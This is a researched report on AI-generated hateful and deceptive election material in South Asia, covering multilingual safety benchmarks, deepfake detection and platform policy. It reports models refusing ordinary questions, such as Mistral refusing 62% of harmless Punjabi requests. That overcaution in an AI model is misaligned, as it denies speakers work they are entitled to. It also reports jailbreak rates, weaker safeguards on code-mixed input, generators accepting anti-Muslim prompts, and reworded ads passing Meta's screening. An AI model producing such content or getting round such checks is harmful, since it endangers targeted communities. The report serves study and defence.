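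In Pattnayak and Chowdhuri's best-known result, a model's answers received the same judgment in all 12 languages only 12.8% of the time. This is less bad than it sounds, because agreement across 12 languages is a very strict test. If a model gave its usual kind of answer 84% of the time in each language, independently, all 12 would match only about 12% of the time. The benchmark also counts a safe answer in one language and a refusal in another as a disagreement, although both are acceptable responses to a hateful request.

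Hindi and Marathi had more safe answers, while Odia, Kannada and Punjabi had more refusals and more answers that the judge found ambiguous. Some of the ambiguity may come from the test itself, because the researchers cut every answer off at 200 tokens, the word fragments that models process, and the judge could label an incomplete answer ambiguous. Many models split Indian scripts into more fragments than English, so answers in those scripts would have been cut off sooner.

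*The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, a review of nearly 300 publications, found a persistent and growing language gap, according to *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026). The gap is in how much researchers study each language, not in how often models fail, so it can grow even while models improve in Bengali.

### Assamese, Sindhi and Pashto

*IndicSafe* and *IndicJR*, a companion benchmark, both leave out Assamese and two of Pakistan's largest regional languages. All three languages have far less digital text than Hindi, Bengali or Urdu. Assamese is the main language of Assam, where the BJP's state branch posted some of the most hostile AI videos.

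Ivanova's results suggest that the gap could be much larger in these languages, at least in some models. It may be smaller for languages that closely resemble a major one. Belarusian is close to Russian, and the model handled it far better than Bashkir or Tajik. Assamese shares much of its vocabulary and nearly all of its script with Bengali. But Tajik is close to Persian and still had the worst result, perhaps because it uses the Cyrillic alphabet. Sindhi and Pashto use extended forms of the Arabic script, as Urdu does, but Pashto is only distantly related to Urdu. Only direct tests could show whether each language follows the pattern of Belarusian or that of Tajik.

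A propagandist in Assam doesn't have to write requests in Assamese. They can ask for an image in English or Hindi, or ask in English for an Assamese voiceover, so the English refusal rate matters too.

### Latin script and code-mixing

Many South Asians type their languages in Latin letters, and many combine two languages, such as Hindi and English, in one message (code-mixing). But safety tests usually use formal text in the native script.

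*IndicJR* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) compared scripts across 12 languages and 12 models. Its "jailbreak success" rate was 76% in native script, 42% in Latin script and 49% when lines alternated between the two. Almost all of these requests were harmless tasks, such as summarising an encyclopedia passage, with wording typical of an attack added. The rates therefore mostly show how often models carried out a harmless task, and the lower rate for Latin script could mean that the script confused the models rather than that it made them safer.

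However, *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* quotes a 2026 survey as finding that safeguards "weaken sharply on low-resource and code-mixed inputs". This doesn't necessarily conflict with the *IndicJR* finding, because *IndicJR* doesn't measure how models handle a typical Hindi-English message. Its text was converted to Latin letters by software using fixed rules, whereas people spell words in many ways, and its mixed version combined two scripts rather than two languages.

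*IndicJR* does include some openly harmful requests, covering chemical, biological and computer-access risks but not religion. In ordinary conversation, models failed to refuse between 12% and 21% of them, but the researchers' checks found no unsafe content in most models' answers. This part of the test had only five requests per language, too few to compare languages. Researchers have begun to study Bengali in more detail. *BanglaVeilGuard* tests it in different scripts, and *Register Shifts Break LLM Safety* (2026) covers different registers and locally grounded harms.

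### Refusing too much

A model can also fail by refusing harmless requests. *IndicSafe* included 125 of these in each language, such as a question about the capital of Kerala. Mistral 7B refused 62% of them in Punjabi and 30% in Bengali. Qwen 1.5 refused 34% in Hindi, and Llama 4 refused 23% in Telugu. Grok-3 and GPT-4o mini refused the fewest.

Mistral and Qwen also had the highest unsafe rates, so their refusals probably came from failing to reliably tell harmful requests from harmless ones in these languages, rather than from caution. For speakers of these languages, the models refuse ordinary questions and still produce abuse.

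A test's format can also cause refusals. In *IndicJR*, GPT-4o refused 65% of harmless requests when it had to fill in a form that offered refusal as an option, but none in ordinary conversation.

Excessive refusal matters during an election because voters and fact-checkers also ask about religion and politics. Someone checking whether a rumour about a temple is true may use much the same words as someone who wants to spread it. Stronger safety training can make this problem worse. As Deng and colleagues raised the share of safety examples in ChatGPT's extra training from 0% to 100%, its rate of safe answers rose from 60% to 91%, but its accuracy on general tests fell from 47% to 35%.

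*IndicGuard* uses a separate model to screen for harmful content instead of retraining the main model. The paper reports no wrongful refusals on XSTest, a set of safe requests about sensitive subjects.

### The cultural gap

A model has a cultural gap when it lacks the local knowledge needed to recognise a request as hateful, whatever language the request is in. BOOM's investigation of Meta AI's image generator is the clearest South Asian example.

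In September 2024, AI images of Muslim men placing rocks on railway tracks appeared on X and Facebook with the "rail jihad" hashtag. *Meta AI's Text-To-Image Feature Weaponised In India To Generate Harmful Imagery* (Rebelo, 2024) traced many such pictures to Meta's free assistant, which is built into WhatsApp, Instagram and Messenger. Other images portrayed Muslim men as child abusers or showed them collecting stones on a mosque terrace to attack a Hindu procession. About 58% of the images carried Meta AI's watermark, and a similarity test suggested that OpenAI's DALL·E had made the rest. Two Facebook pages, with 45,000 and 22,000 followers, posted AI pictures of Muslim women in intimate poses with Hindu men.

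Meta launched the assistant in India in June 2024. The Center for the Study of Organized Hate's collection of anti-Muslim AI images began to grow quickly that month, but the timing doesn't prove that Meta's tool caused the rise.

Rebelo and the researcher Himanshu Panday then made 240 requests based on the images they had found. Some described a picture in detail, while others were a single hateful line. Meta AI and Adobe Firefly accepted 92%, ChatGPT 90%, Microsoft Copilot 71% and Google's Gemini 4%. Gemini's low rate probably reflects Google's decision that February to pause its images of people, after an unrelated controversy over historical pictures, rather than a better understanding of India.

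The requests that Rebelo quotes are in English, so a language gap can't explain why the generators accepted them. Meta reviewed the images and said they did not violate its policies, which suggests a different reason. Deepfake Watch, a newsletter from BOOM's reporters, pointed out that a man in a skullcap holding a stone beside a railway line may look harmless to Meta, but an Indian viewer who knows the conspiracy theory would see him as a saboteur.

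Kiran Garimella, who reviewed the images for BOOM, called them "fear speech". Fear speech presents a group as a threat rather than insulting it openly, as hate speech does, and may contain no abusive words. A filter that looks for slurs or calls to violence will miss it.

Missing local knowledge is only part of the explanation, however. Some of the requests openly described Muslims committing crimes against Hindus, and recognizing the problem with those takes little knowledge of India. BOOM also didn't test equally hostile requests about groups in the United States or Europe. If the generators had accepted 90% of those too, the cause would be lax rules in general rather than a cultural gap.

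Later tests of Google's tools suggest that the problem persisted as the company moved from images to video. Deepfake Watch's *BJP Is Normalising AI Hate* reports that BOOM obtained three inflammatory clips about Muslims from Veo 3, without a warning or a visible AI label. Three hand-picked tests can't show how often Veo 3 produces such clips.

Models can also reproduce local prejudice even when they lack the local knowledge needed to refuse a request. *Grok's 'Terrorist' Test* (Rizwan, 2026) reports that when BOOM asked Grok to remove a terrorist from photographs, without saying who was meant or naming a religion, Grok erased people based on stereotypes about their clothing and appearance.

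The main studies cover different combinations of language and subject:

| | Widely recognised harms | Locally coded harms |
|---|---|---|
| **Requests in English** | Yong and colleagues; Deng and colleagues; Zhang and colleagues | Rebelo |
| **Requests in South Asian languages** | Yong and colleagues; Deng and colleagues; Zhang and colleagues | Pattnayak and Chowdhuri (*IndicSafe*) |

The language gap is the difference between the two rows within a column, and the cultural gap is the difference between the two columns within a row. To separate them properly, researchers would have to test the same models on all four combinations, with requests of similar severity. Rebelo's results aren't directly comparable with those from *IndicSafe*, because one study tested image generators and the other tested text. *IndicSafe*'s requests were first written in English, so publishing the English results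 would be an easy first step.

### Requests with nothing to refuse

Some election material would get past a model even if its safeguards worked equally well across languages and cultures. To make one of Bangladesh's synthetic Hindu voters, a campaigner only had to ask for a woman with vermilion in her hair telling a street interviewer which party she supports. That request insults nobody, copies no real person's face or voice, and could also come from a film-maker.

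A clip of an invented voter becomes deceptive when somebody posts it as a real interview, and the model can't observe that. A company could block every invented voter, but that would also block satire, drama and openly labelled campaign advertisements. A rule against election content would block fewer innocent users, but a campaigner could evade it by leaving out the party's name and adding it later in a caption or voiceover. AI labels and disclosure rules suit this problem better than refusal does.

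The same applies to much of the text. Rewording a slogan fifty times is a routine task for a language model, whether the versions are meant for one leaflet or fifty fake accounts.

### Open-weight models

Refusal also offers limited protection when anyone can download the model. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Users can run these models on their own computers and retrain them to weaken their safety training. The developer can't see users' requests, close their accounts or withdraw the copies they already have.

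Open image models were good enough for hostile election material by 2024. That year the campaign group Ekō tested Meta's advertising checks with manipulated images, including one of immigrants crowding India's border. According to The Wire's *Meta Approved AI-Manipulated Political Ads During India's Election*, Ekō's researchers made the images easily with Stable Diffusion, which has open weights, and with the commercial tools Midjourney and DALL·E. The two models with the highest unsafe rates in *IndicSafe*, Mistral 7B and Qwen 1.5 7B, also have open weights and are small enough to run on a good home computer. A propagandist needs only one model that complies, so strict safeguards at one company can't make up for weak ones at another.

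Even so, many people who make this material have used the most accessible tools. Most of the images in BOOM's investigation carried Meta's watermark. A man who produced anti-Muslim Facebook videos told The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) that everything on the page was AI, including its name, and mentioned Grok and Google's image generator Whisk. Both are commercial services whose owners could have refused such requests.

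## How well can AI fakes and hate speech be detected in South Asian languages?

Fact-checkers can usually expose an AI fake once they find the genuine footage behind it. Automated tools are less dependable. Audio detectors trained on English speech had error rates from 8% to 93% on Indian languages, and even a good detector would produce mostly false alarms if it scanned everything people post. Software also has trouble recognising communal hatred, because much of the material in these elections contained no slur.

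Detecting AI-generated content is a separate task from detecting hate speech. A perfect AI detector would flag the harmless good-morning greetings that made up much of the AI imagery on WhatsApp, but it would not flag Modi's speeches about infiltrators, because they were real.

### How an audio detector scores a clip

People make fake speech in two main ways, according to *IndieFake Dataset* (2025). Text-to-speech software reads a script in a chosen voice, while voice conversion makes a recording of one person sound like another. Either can leave traces in the sound that a listener wouldn't notice.

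A detector first turns a recording into measurements, such as how the sound's energy is spread between low and high frequencies. *Detection of AI Synthesized Hindi Speech* (Bhatia, Agrawal and colleagues, 2022) used the overall shape of the sound, how it changes from moment to moment, and bicoherence, which shows whether different frequencies are linked in ways that are unusual in a human voice. A classifier, which is software trained on clips already labelled real or fake, then combines the measurements into a single score. The detector compares this score with a threshold to give a verdict.

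The choice of threshold determines which mistakes the detector makes. Suppose it gives higher scores to clips that seem real, and flags everything below the threshold as fake. These invented figures show what happens as the threshold rises:

| Threshold | Real clips wrongly flagged | Fakes missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2% | 18% |
| 0.5 | 7% | 7% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 2% |

The equal error rate, 7% here, is the error rate at the threshold where both kinds of mistake are equally common. In a real test the two rates may never match exactly, so researchers average them at the threshold where they are closest, as *Bona fide Cross Testing Reveals Weak Spot in Audio Deepfake Detection Systems* (2025) explains. A perfect detector has an equal error rate of 0%, and random guessing gives 50%.

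*Classical Machine Learning Baselines for Deepfake Audio Detection on the Fake-or-Real Dataset* (2026) tested older, simpler classifiers on two-second clips of English. One of them had an equal error rate of about 7.3%, while the simplest models classified only about 75% of clips correctly.

An equal error rate can make a detector look better than it will be in use, because researchers find the threshold after the test, when they know which clips are fake. A fact-checker has to choose one beforehand. If a detector gives all Hindi speech lower scores than English speech, a threshold chosen for English will flag many genuine Hindi recordings as fake, even if the detector scores Hindi fakes even lower.

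### Results in Indian languages, Bengali and Urdu

IndicSynth, released in 2025, is a large collection of synthetic speech in 12 Indian languages. Its creators combined samples from it with real Indian recordings and tested three detectors trained on ASVspoof 2019, a standard English dataset. According to *Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (2026), they reported equal error rates from 8% to 93%.

An error rate of 93% is much worse than guessing. The detector picked up a consistent difference between the real and fake clips but labelled them the wrong way round, so swapping its labels would have cut the rate to 7%. One possible reason is that a feature the detector had learned to associate with English fakes, such as a type of background noise, was more common in the real Indian recordings.

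Both the languages and the voice generators were unfamiliar to these detectors, so we can't tell how much each contributed to the errors. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to make fakes in English and Hindi with the same generator and compare a detector's errors on each.

*Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* reports far better results for a newer commercial detector. It caught 99.998% of IndicSynth's 741,594 fakes in Hindi, Tamil, Bengali and Telugu, missing only 17. But IndicSynth contains no real speech, so a detector that called every clip fake would have scored 100%, and the paper acknowledges that the test doesn't measure false alarms. The fakes also came from only three voice generators, so the result is weak evidence of how well the detector would catch fakes made with others.

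*BanglaFake* (Fahad, Asif and Sikder, 2025) contains 13,796 real and 12,796 synthetic Bengali utterances. Thirty native speakers rated the synthetic speech 3.40 for naturalness and 4.01 for intelligibility on what is normally a five-point scale, so they found it easy to understand but not fully natural. A detector trained on these clips may come to rely on flaws that a better voice clone doesn't have. The researchers also found it hard to separate real clips from fake ones when they plotted a common set of sound measurements, which suggests that simple measurements may not be enough to detect even imperfect Bengali fakes.

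The Urdu data cover fewer voices. *WER We Stand* (2024), a speech recognition study, reports that the real recordings in CSaLT, an Urdu deepfake dataset, total 42.9 hours from 17 speakers. A detector trained on so few people may learn to recognise their voices or microphones instead of the differences between real and fake speech. The study also used an Urdu collection with 200 speakers from seven regions of Pakistan, but it was made for speech recognition and contains no fakes. Researchers have plenty of genuine Urdu speech to use, so the harder job is producing matching fakes with enough different tools.

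Accents can make fakes harder to detect even in English. *IndieFake Dataset* argues that the largest standard dataset lacks Indian speakers, and adds 50, with 11.3 hours of real speech and 15.8 hours of fakes. This data would help detect fakes of Indian politicians speaking English, but most campaign speeches are in other languages.

### New generators and WhatsApp compression

Detectors are trained on existing fakes, so they may miss speech made with any new method. *Indic-CodecFake meets SATYAM* (2026) addresses one such method, speech generation using neural audio codecs, in Indian languages. A neural audio codec compresses speech into a string of codes and rebuilds the sound from them. Some newer voice generators produce these codes directly, which leaves different traces from older methods. If messaging services adopt such codecs for calls and voice notes, genuine recordings could carry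 some of the same traces.

WhatsApp compresses the recordings people send, which removes fine detail that a detector may need. The evidence on how much this matters is indirect. In the English test of simple classifiers, the best reported error rate was slightly lower, at about 6.6%, on recordings with a lower sampling rate, which contain no very high frequencies. Losing those frequencies therefore doesn't necessarily make detection worse. But compression also distorts the frequencies that remain, and a clip that has passed through several phones may have been compressed several times. The Indian results above come from clean research files, so detectors would probably do worse on forwarded voice notes.

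Forgers can also damage a recording on purpose. For example, the background noise apparently added to the fake Imran Khan boycott call may have hidden flaws in the voice.

### Video

Most video detectors were designed for face swaps and voice clones, according to Shaastra, a magazine published by the Indian Institute of Technology Madras. These fakes alter a real recording, so a detector can look for places where the altered part doesn't match the rest. Newer models generate the whole scene, so there may be no original to compare it with.

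Finding the original footage, when it exists, is usually the most convincing check, because viewers can compare the two videos themselves rather than trust a detector's score. In May 2026, X users shared a video of Suvendu Adhikari, West Bengal's new BJP chief minister, apparently promising to eradicate the state's Muslims. For BOOM's *Video Of Suvendu Adhikari Threatening Elimination Of Muslims From Bengal Is Deepfake*, Das (2026) tested the video with several detectors and also found the news agency PTI's original footage, in which Adhikari says nothing of the kind.

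Some wholly synthetic videos are still easy to identify. The clip of a supposed Bangladeshi in Kolkata who said that his countrymen would soon rule West Bengal carried a watermark from OpenAI's Sora. BOOM reports that a tool from Hive rated it 99.9% likely to contain AI content, and that Hiya's voice detector gave the audio an authenticity score of 1 out of 100. Other videos have visible flaws. On 28 April 2026, a day before West Bengal's second round of voting, the BJP politician Agnimitra Paul shared a video of the state's education minister, Bratya Basu, apparently taking a bribe. Alt News noticed that Basu's mouth briefly warped while he talked on the phone.

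Detectors can also give conflicting results. One video combined real Al Jazeera footage of protests in Bangladesh with a false voiceover blaming India for the killing of Sharif Osman Hadi, a Bangladeshi student leader. The Quint reported that Hiya's tool scored the audio 26 out of 100, indicating a likely deepfake, but Hive's tool did not flag the video. Hive's tool may have relied mainly on the pictures, which were real. A fact-checker who used only Hive's tool might have accepted the clip as real.

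Another video about Hadi's killing used a cloned voice of the Indian journalist Palki Sharma. NewsMeter ran the audio through Deepfake-O-Meter, an online collection of detectors developed at the University at Buffalo, and two of them rated it 83.6% and 67.3% likely to be AI-generated. NewsMeter also had other evidence, including unnatural lip movements. That evidence matters because running many detectors increases the chance of a false alarm. If ten detectors each wrongly flag 5% of real clips, and their mistakes are independent, a real clip has a 40% chance of being flagged by at least one and a 9% chance of being flagged by at least two. Detectors trained on similar data often make the same mistakes, so the actual figures would differ, but a fact-checker should still report how many detectors did not flag the clip.

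None of these tools can expose a cheapfake. DFRAC's *Digital Faultlines* found that presenting old videos as new, including footage of communal clashes in other states, was among the most pervasive tactics in the 2026 West Bengal election. An AI detector would correctly classify such a video as real.

Knowing a smaller language can help trace a misleading video. One video seemed to show security forces arriving in West Bengal for the election. CyberPeace's *Old Manipur Convoy Video Falsely Linked to CRPF Deployment in West Bengal* found earlier copies from February 2025 with the original sound. A journalist from Manipur, a state in India's north-east, recognised announcements in Manipuri telling people to stay indoors. Someone had removed this audio, the best clue to where the video came from, from the version circulating in West Bengal.

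### AI-written text

Text is harder to check than sound or video. Many detectors use a language model to measure how predictable each word is, because models tend to choose more predictable words than people do. A short political comment contains too few words for a reliable measurement. In a low-resource language such as Assamese, the detector's model may also be poor at predicting what a person would write.

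Even when a detector correctly flags text as AI-written, that may reveal little about whether the message is sincere. A volunteer who writes an honest message in Bengali and uses AI to translate it into Hindi will produce text that looks AI-written. Investigating who controls the accounts, as OpenAI did with STOIC, is a more useful way to find fake supporters.

### Why most alarms would be false

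When AI images are rare, most of the images that even an accurate detector flags can be real. At Chauchard and Garimella's estimate of 1.1%, 10,000 ordinary WhatsApp images would include about 110 made with AI. A detector that caught 90% of AI images and wrongly flagged 5% of real ones would flag 99 of those 110, along with about 495 of the 9,890 real images, so only about one flag in six would be correct.

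If the detector found all 110 AI images but still flagged 5% of the real ones, the share of its flags that were right would rise only from 17% to about 18%. For half the flags to be right, a detector that catches 90% of AI images would have to cut its false alarm rate from 5% to 1%. A 99.998% catch rate on fakes therefore doesn't show how reliable a detector's flags are unless its false alarm rate is also reported.

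The same detector is much more useful to a fact-checker, because people have already picked out the suspicious items. The table shows its results on 10,000 items from three sources. The two shares for fact-checkers are invented.

| Source of the items | AI-made | Correct flags | False alarms | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary WhatsApp images | 110 | 99 | 495 | 17% |
| Fact-checkers' queue, 20% AI | 2,000 | 1,800 | 400 | 82% |
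| Fact-checkers' queue, 50% AI | 5,000 | 4,500 | 250 | 95% |

A platform that used the detector to label images automatically would put most of its AI labels on real photographs. Using it to choose images for people to review, as Chauchard and Garimella did, would do less damage, but reviewers would still spend most of their time on false alarms.

AI images that are also hateful are even harder to find, since only about one in 10,000 images would be both. Suppose a hate speech classifier had the same error rates as the AI detector, and the two tools' errors were independent. Flagging only the images that both tools picked out would usually catch the one hateful AI image in 10,000, along with about 30 false positives. A person could check those quickly, but WhatsApp carries far more than 10,000 images, so there would be many more to check.

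### How India's Deepfakes Analysis Unit handles a tip

WhatsApp's encryption prevents outsiders from searching messages for fakes, so fact-checkers depend on users to send them in. *Tiplines to uncover misinformation on encrypted platforms* (Kazemi, Garimella and colleagues, 2022) studied a WhatsApp tipline from India's 2019 election. The Deepfakes Analysis Unit also relies on users to send in suspected AI-generated content. The Misinformation Combat Alliance, an association of fact-checkers, set it up in March 2024, less than a month before voting began in that year's election.

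According to Meta's *MCA’s WhatsApp Helpline* (2024), users can forward an audio note or video to the Unit's WhatsApp number to ask whether AI made all or part of it, and the Unit sends back an assessment. Meta, which owns WhatsApp, launched the service with the Alliance. The tipline works in English, Hindi, Tamil and Telugu, but not in Bengali or Assamese, the main languages of the two state elections where communal AI material later drew the most attention.

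A Bangladeshi case shows what an examination involves. In February 2025, Facebook users shared a video in which Sheikh Hasina, the ousted prime minister, seemed to admit creating the secret detention centres known as *aynaghor*, or "house of mirrors". *Sheikh Hasina's Confession On Detention Centres In Bangladesh Is A Deepfake* (Chowdhury, 2025) reports BOOM's investigation, for which the Unit ran the clip through detection tools and consulted Contrails AI, a detection company, which rated the audio 1% likely to be real and the video 31%. The video probably scored higher because the forger had altered real footage. BOOM traced that footage to a 2019 interview Hasina gave to BBC News Bangla, which made the case that the clip was fake much stronger than the scores alone did.

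*How is WhatsApp’s tipline helping combat deepfakes in India* (Singh, 2024) reports that the tipline had received "hundreds of messages" by 31 May 2024, near the end of India's national election. This low number fits other evidence that deceptive AI was rare in that election, but it could also mean that few people knew about the tipline or that few doubted what they saw.

It is unclear how long the Unit usually takes to reply. Consulting outside experts and searching for original footage can easily take longer than a campaign allows. The video of Basu taking a bribe was on X by 27 April, which left fact-checkers less than two days before people voted. The tipline was also designed for sound and video, so it is poorly suited to the still images that made up much of the anti-Muslim AI material on social media. Many of those images made no factual claim to check.

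### The Humayun Kabir video

Nobody settled whether a video released before West Bengal's 2026 election was real. Humayun Kabir, a Muslim politician, founded his own party after the governing Trinamool Congress suspended him in late 2025 over his plan to build a mosque modelled on the Babri mosque in Ayodhya. On 9 April 2026, two weeks before voting began, Trinamool released a 19-minute video in which a man who looks like Kabir describes a deal worth 1,000 crore rupees (10 billion) to help the BJP by drawing Muslim votes away from Trinamool. The man says he has already received a fifth of the money, according to ThePrint's *Political row in Bengal over Humayun Kabir video* (2026).

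Kabir called the video AI-generated and threatened to sue. The BJP denied any deal. Its leaders also cast doubt on the video, and Amit Shah said the chief minister, Mamata Banerjee, "can make 2,000 such videos", according to National Herald's *West Bengal*. Lokmat Times (2026) reports that Prime Minister Modi accused Trinamool of circulating fake videos but did not name Kabir.

No forensic test of the video is publicly known, and PTI said it could not verify the recording. Sarkar and Mittal, in *Electoral Integrity in the Age of Deepfakes*, write that "subsequent scrutiny" suggested somebody had used AI to alter parts of an otherwise apparently authentic recording. They don't say who examined it or how, so their statement can't settle whether it was altered.

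Kabir's own comments suggest that a real conversation took place and that the video was not completely fabricated. On 10 April he complained that "a video from December 19 is being made viral on April 8", according to the Free Press Journal. He also objected that the clip did not show whom he was talking to or the context of "the remarks". These complaints don't prove that he said everything in the video, because a forger could have put a cloned voice over part of a genuine recording. He may also have been repeating the date that others gave for the video.

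To test the video properly, examiners would need the original file and the device that recorded it, because a copy from social media lacks much of the useful evidence. One of the most important questions is who filmed the video, since that person could supply the original and say when and where the meeting happened. When reporters asked the Trinamool minister Firhad Hakim who had filmed it, he replied, "That is not important." Hakim had good reason to understand the danger of fakes, since the BJP had used a deepfake of him in the same campaign.

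Telangana Today's *Bengal polls* (2026) reports that Kabir asked the Calcutta High Court on 17 April to order an investigation, but Hindusthan Samachar's *Humayun Kabir Moves Calcutta High Court Over Sting Video Row* attributes the petition to a founding member of his party. The court was due to consider it on 22 April, the day before voting began, which left almost no time for a forensic examination.

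AIMIM, a Muslim-led party based in Hyderabad, did not wait for one before ending its alliance with Kabir on 10 April because of the video. Kabir still won both seats he stood in, by margins of 58,876 and 27,943 votes, according to the Election Commission of India's *General Election to Assembly Constituencies* (2026). His party won no others, although he had said it could take nearly 100. His supporters may have believed his denial, or believed the video and not cared. His party might have lost the other seats even without the video.

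If the recording is genuine, Kabir's denial was an attempt to exploit the liar's dividend, the benefit of dismissing real evidence as AI-made. If it is fake, he lost an ally because of a deepfake. Shah's remark about 2,000 videos could have a wider effect than either the denial or a deepfake, because it gives BJP supporters a reason to reject any recording that Trinamool publishes, without checking it.

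A similar dispute began in November 2026, when Trinamool was in opposition. One of its MPs, Abhishek Banerjee, showed video clips at a press conference that implicated West Bengal police in forging affidavits to help a political party. Police registered a criminal case after someone complained that the clips were fabricated, according to webindia123's *WB* (2026). The state police's cyber crime wing is due to investigate. Because the clips implicate members of the same force, Trinamool's supporters may not trust its findings even if they are correct.

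### Recognising hatred

A hate speech classifier works much like an audio detector. People label examples, the software learns to score new ones, and a threshold turns each score into a decision. A general language model can also classify hate speech from written instructions, without training on labelled examples.

Language affects how reliable such judgments are. GPT-4o, which judged answers in the *IndicSafe* benchmark, agreed with human annotators less in Nepali than in Hindi, Bengali or Urdu. The benchmark also covered harms other than hatred, and its fairly formal answers were probably easier to judge than slang-filled social media posts.

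People often disagree about what is hateful, as Nemani and Garimella's annotators did, and this limits any classifier trained on their labels. A classifier that learns the majority's view will not flag any message that most annotators consider routine. Members of the targeted community might judge those messages differently, but a majority vote can hide their opinion. The classifier might still score well for accuracy, because the test would use the same kind of labels.

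Code-mixing and informal spelling also make detection harder. Someone typing Hindi in Latin letters can write the word for "Muslim" as "musalman", "musalmaan" or "muslman", and put it in the middle of an English sentence. A classifier trained on Hindi in its usual script may not recognize these spellings as the same word. Users can also invent new spellings to avoid moderation.

Coded language can also use ordinary words with their usual spelling. A filter that looks for the slur "Miya" would miss a post that says "Bangladeshi", the wording Sarma wanted for the shooting video. But a filter for "Bangladeshi" would also flag news reports, cricket scores and people describing their own nationality. "Rail jihad" is easier to filter for, though fact-checks that debunk the theory also use the phrase.

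Clothing alone may convey the accusation in a picture. An object-recognition system could correctly identify everything in a "rail jihad" image yet fail to detect that the combination is hateful. A company could train its system to flag skullcaps near railway lines, but this would also catch ordinary photographs of Muslim passengers and railway workers, and too strict a rule would remove pictures of the people it was meant to protect. Flagging Bangladesh's synthetic Hindu voters by their vermilion and bangles would pose a similar problem, because millions of real women wear them.

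Software usually has to transcribe the speech in videos and voice notes before it can check for hate speech, and a transcription mistake can hide a slur or create one. *WER We Stand* tested nine speech recognition models on Urdu, using both prepared text read aloud and ordinary conversation, which is harder to transcribe because people interrupt themselves and speak less clearly. Rally speeches and street interviews add crowd noise and regional accents. Transcription also can't detect accusations that a video makes only through pictures.

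Even with a perfect transcript, a classifier may be unable to detect why somebody posted the words. The Bangladeshi content creator's threat against Hindus was identical whether an account reposted it with approval or as a warning, so a moderator could identify its supporters only from the captions and the accounts' histories.

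## What have the platforms done?

Every major platform forbids hate speech, and Meta (which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp), YouTube and TikTok also require AI labels on realistic synthetic video. They have enforced both rules poorly in South Asian elections. In most of the samples researchers collected in 2025 and 2026, nearly all the AI-generated political posts lacked a label. When one group reported 187 hateful AI posts, the platforms removed one of them. On 2 December 2026, after Bangladesh, Assam and West Bengal had voted, Meta announced that it would reduce the reach of realistic AI content that creators don't disclose (Bell, 2026, *Meta will start penalizing accounts that don't label 'realistic' AI content*).

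### What the companies promised

Meta began adding a "Made with AI" label to ordinary posts in May 2024. Photographers complained that it was labelling real photographs with small edits, according to PetaPixel's *Instagram is Changing How It Labels AI Content, Again* (2024). Meta changed the wording to "AI info" in July and changed the system again in September. It now puts a visible label on content that it recognises as created with AI, but puts the notice in the post's menu if AI only modified the content. Even if Meta had detected the Assam BJP's altered photograph of Gaurav Gogoi, viewers on Facebook or Instagram would have had to open a menu to learn that it had been edited.

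Until December 2026, Meta required users to disclose AI only in photorealistic video and realistic audio. Still images and cartoons were exempt. The new rule adds realistic images, according to *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content* (Dupré, 2026). Obviously unreal content remains exempt. When Meta detects AI content that should have been disclosed, it will limit the content's reach until the creator discloses the AI or wins a review. It will also stop recommending accounts that repeatedly break the rule.

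Toma describes TikTok's rules as stricter than Meta's were in 2025, because TikTok's already covered realistic images as well as video and audio. YouTube also requires creators to disclose synthetic content and calls for more prominent labels on content about sensitive subjects such as elections, according to Abrar and Islam. Bellingcat reports that X has a policy against hateful conduct and that some users noticed a new AI label feature in February 2026.

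Meta rarely removes a post just because it is false. According to Meta's *AI Generated Video in Iran-Israel conflict*, the company removes misinformation that is likely to contribute directly to imminent physical harm or to interfere with political processes. It tries to make other misinformation less common, partly by reducing the reach of posts that independent fact-checkers rate as false or altered. In January 2025, Meta announced the end of its fact-checking programme in the United States, but it still uses fact-checkers elsewhere.

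### The advertisements that Meta approved

In May 2024, while India was voting, the campaign group Ekō and India Civil Watch International tested Meta's screening of advertisements. Ekō's *As India election underway, Meta approves series of violent, inflammatory, Islamophobic AI-generated ads* describes 22 advertisements in English, Hindi, Bengali, Gujarati and Kannada. Several called for people to burn Muslims. One demanded the execution of a prominent politician for supposed loyalty to Pakistan, and two claimed that people were destroying voting machines and called for an uprising. Each had an AI-generated picture, such as a place of worship on fire.

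The researchers submitted the advertisements from new Facebook accounts outside India and scheduled them for districts in the "silence period", when the Election Commission forbids election advertising. This period begins 48 hours before polling. Between 8 and 13 May, Meta approved 14 of the 22 advertisements, each within 24 hours. It rejected five for hate speech or incitement and three because they might count as political advertising, which requires an authorised account. The researchers withdrew the approved advertisements before publication.

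Meta replied by asking for details of the content so it could investigate. It said political advertisers must go through its authorisation process, that it removes content that breaks its rules whether or not AI made it, and that advertisers are responsible for obeying the law. The Election Commission had a priority channel for reporting illegal content, and Meta said it took down any potentially illegal advertisements the Commission reported during silence periods.

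This reply doesn't address the main finding. Ekō's accounts had no authorisation, yet Meta approved their advertisements attacking opposition parties, so the safeguard Meta cited had failed. The priority channel is also weak protection against an advertisement that runs for only two days, since officials have to notice it first.

Ekō's *Meta fails to stop violent and inflammatory AI-generated ads targeting Indian voters* (2024) quotes Ekō campaigner Maen Hammad as saying that Meta "can't even detect a handful of violent AI-generated images". But the test is better evidence about how Meta screens text than about how it screens images. Meta should have rejected a call to burn Muslims whatever picture came with it. Ekō also didn't submit the same texts with ordinary photographs, so the test can't show whether AI images made approval more likely.

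Ekō's test shows that a stranger with no verified identity could get incitement past Meta's first check in the middle of an election, and could revise a rejected advertisement in a few minutes. After changing a few words or generating a new picture, Ekō got approval in less than 12 hours for a version of one advertisement that called for burning Muslims' places of worship. The 14 approvals don't mean that Meta accepts 64% of hateful advertising, because Ekō wrote the advertisements itself and adjusted some to get them through. None of the advertisements ran, so nobody knows whether Meta would have caught them later or added an AI label.

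For evidence about real advertisers, Ekō cites its earlier investigation with India Civil Watch International and Foundation The London Story. The three groups reported that far-right networks aligned with the BJP were using loopholes to avoid Meta's rule that political advertisements must name who paid for them.

Meta (2025) says that it has since extended its labels on advertising, starting in 2024 with advertisements made or significantly edited with its own AI tools. Those labels would not have covered Ekō's pictures, which were not made with Meta's tools. PhoneArena's *AI-made ads on Facebook and Instagram will carry clearer labels* reports that the company later planned to label images from other companies' tools too. Meta says the label may appear at the top of the advertisement or inside its menu. Nobody is known to have repeated Ekō's test in South Asia, so it is unclear whether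 the screening for hate has improved.

### How many posts had a label

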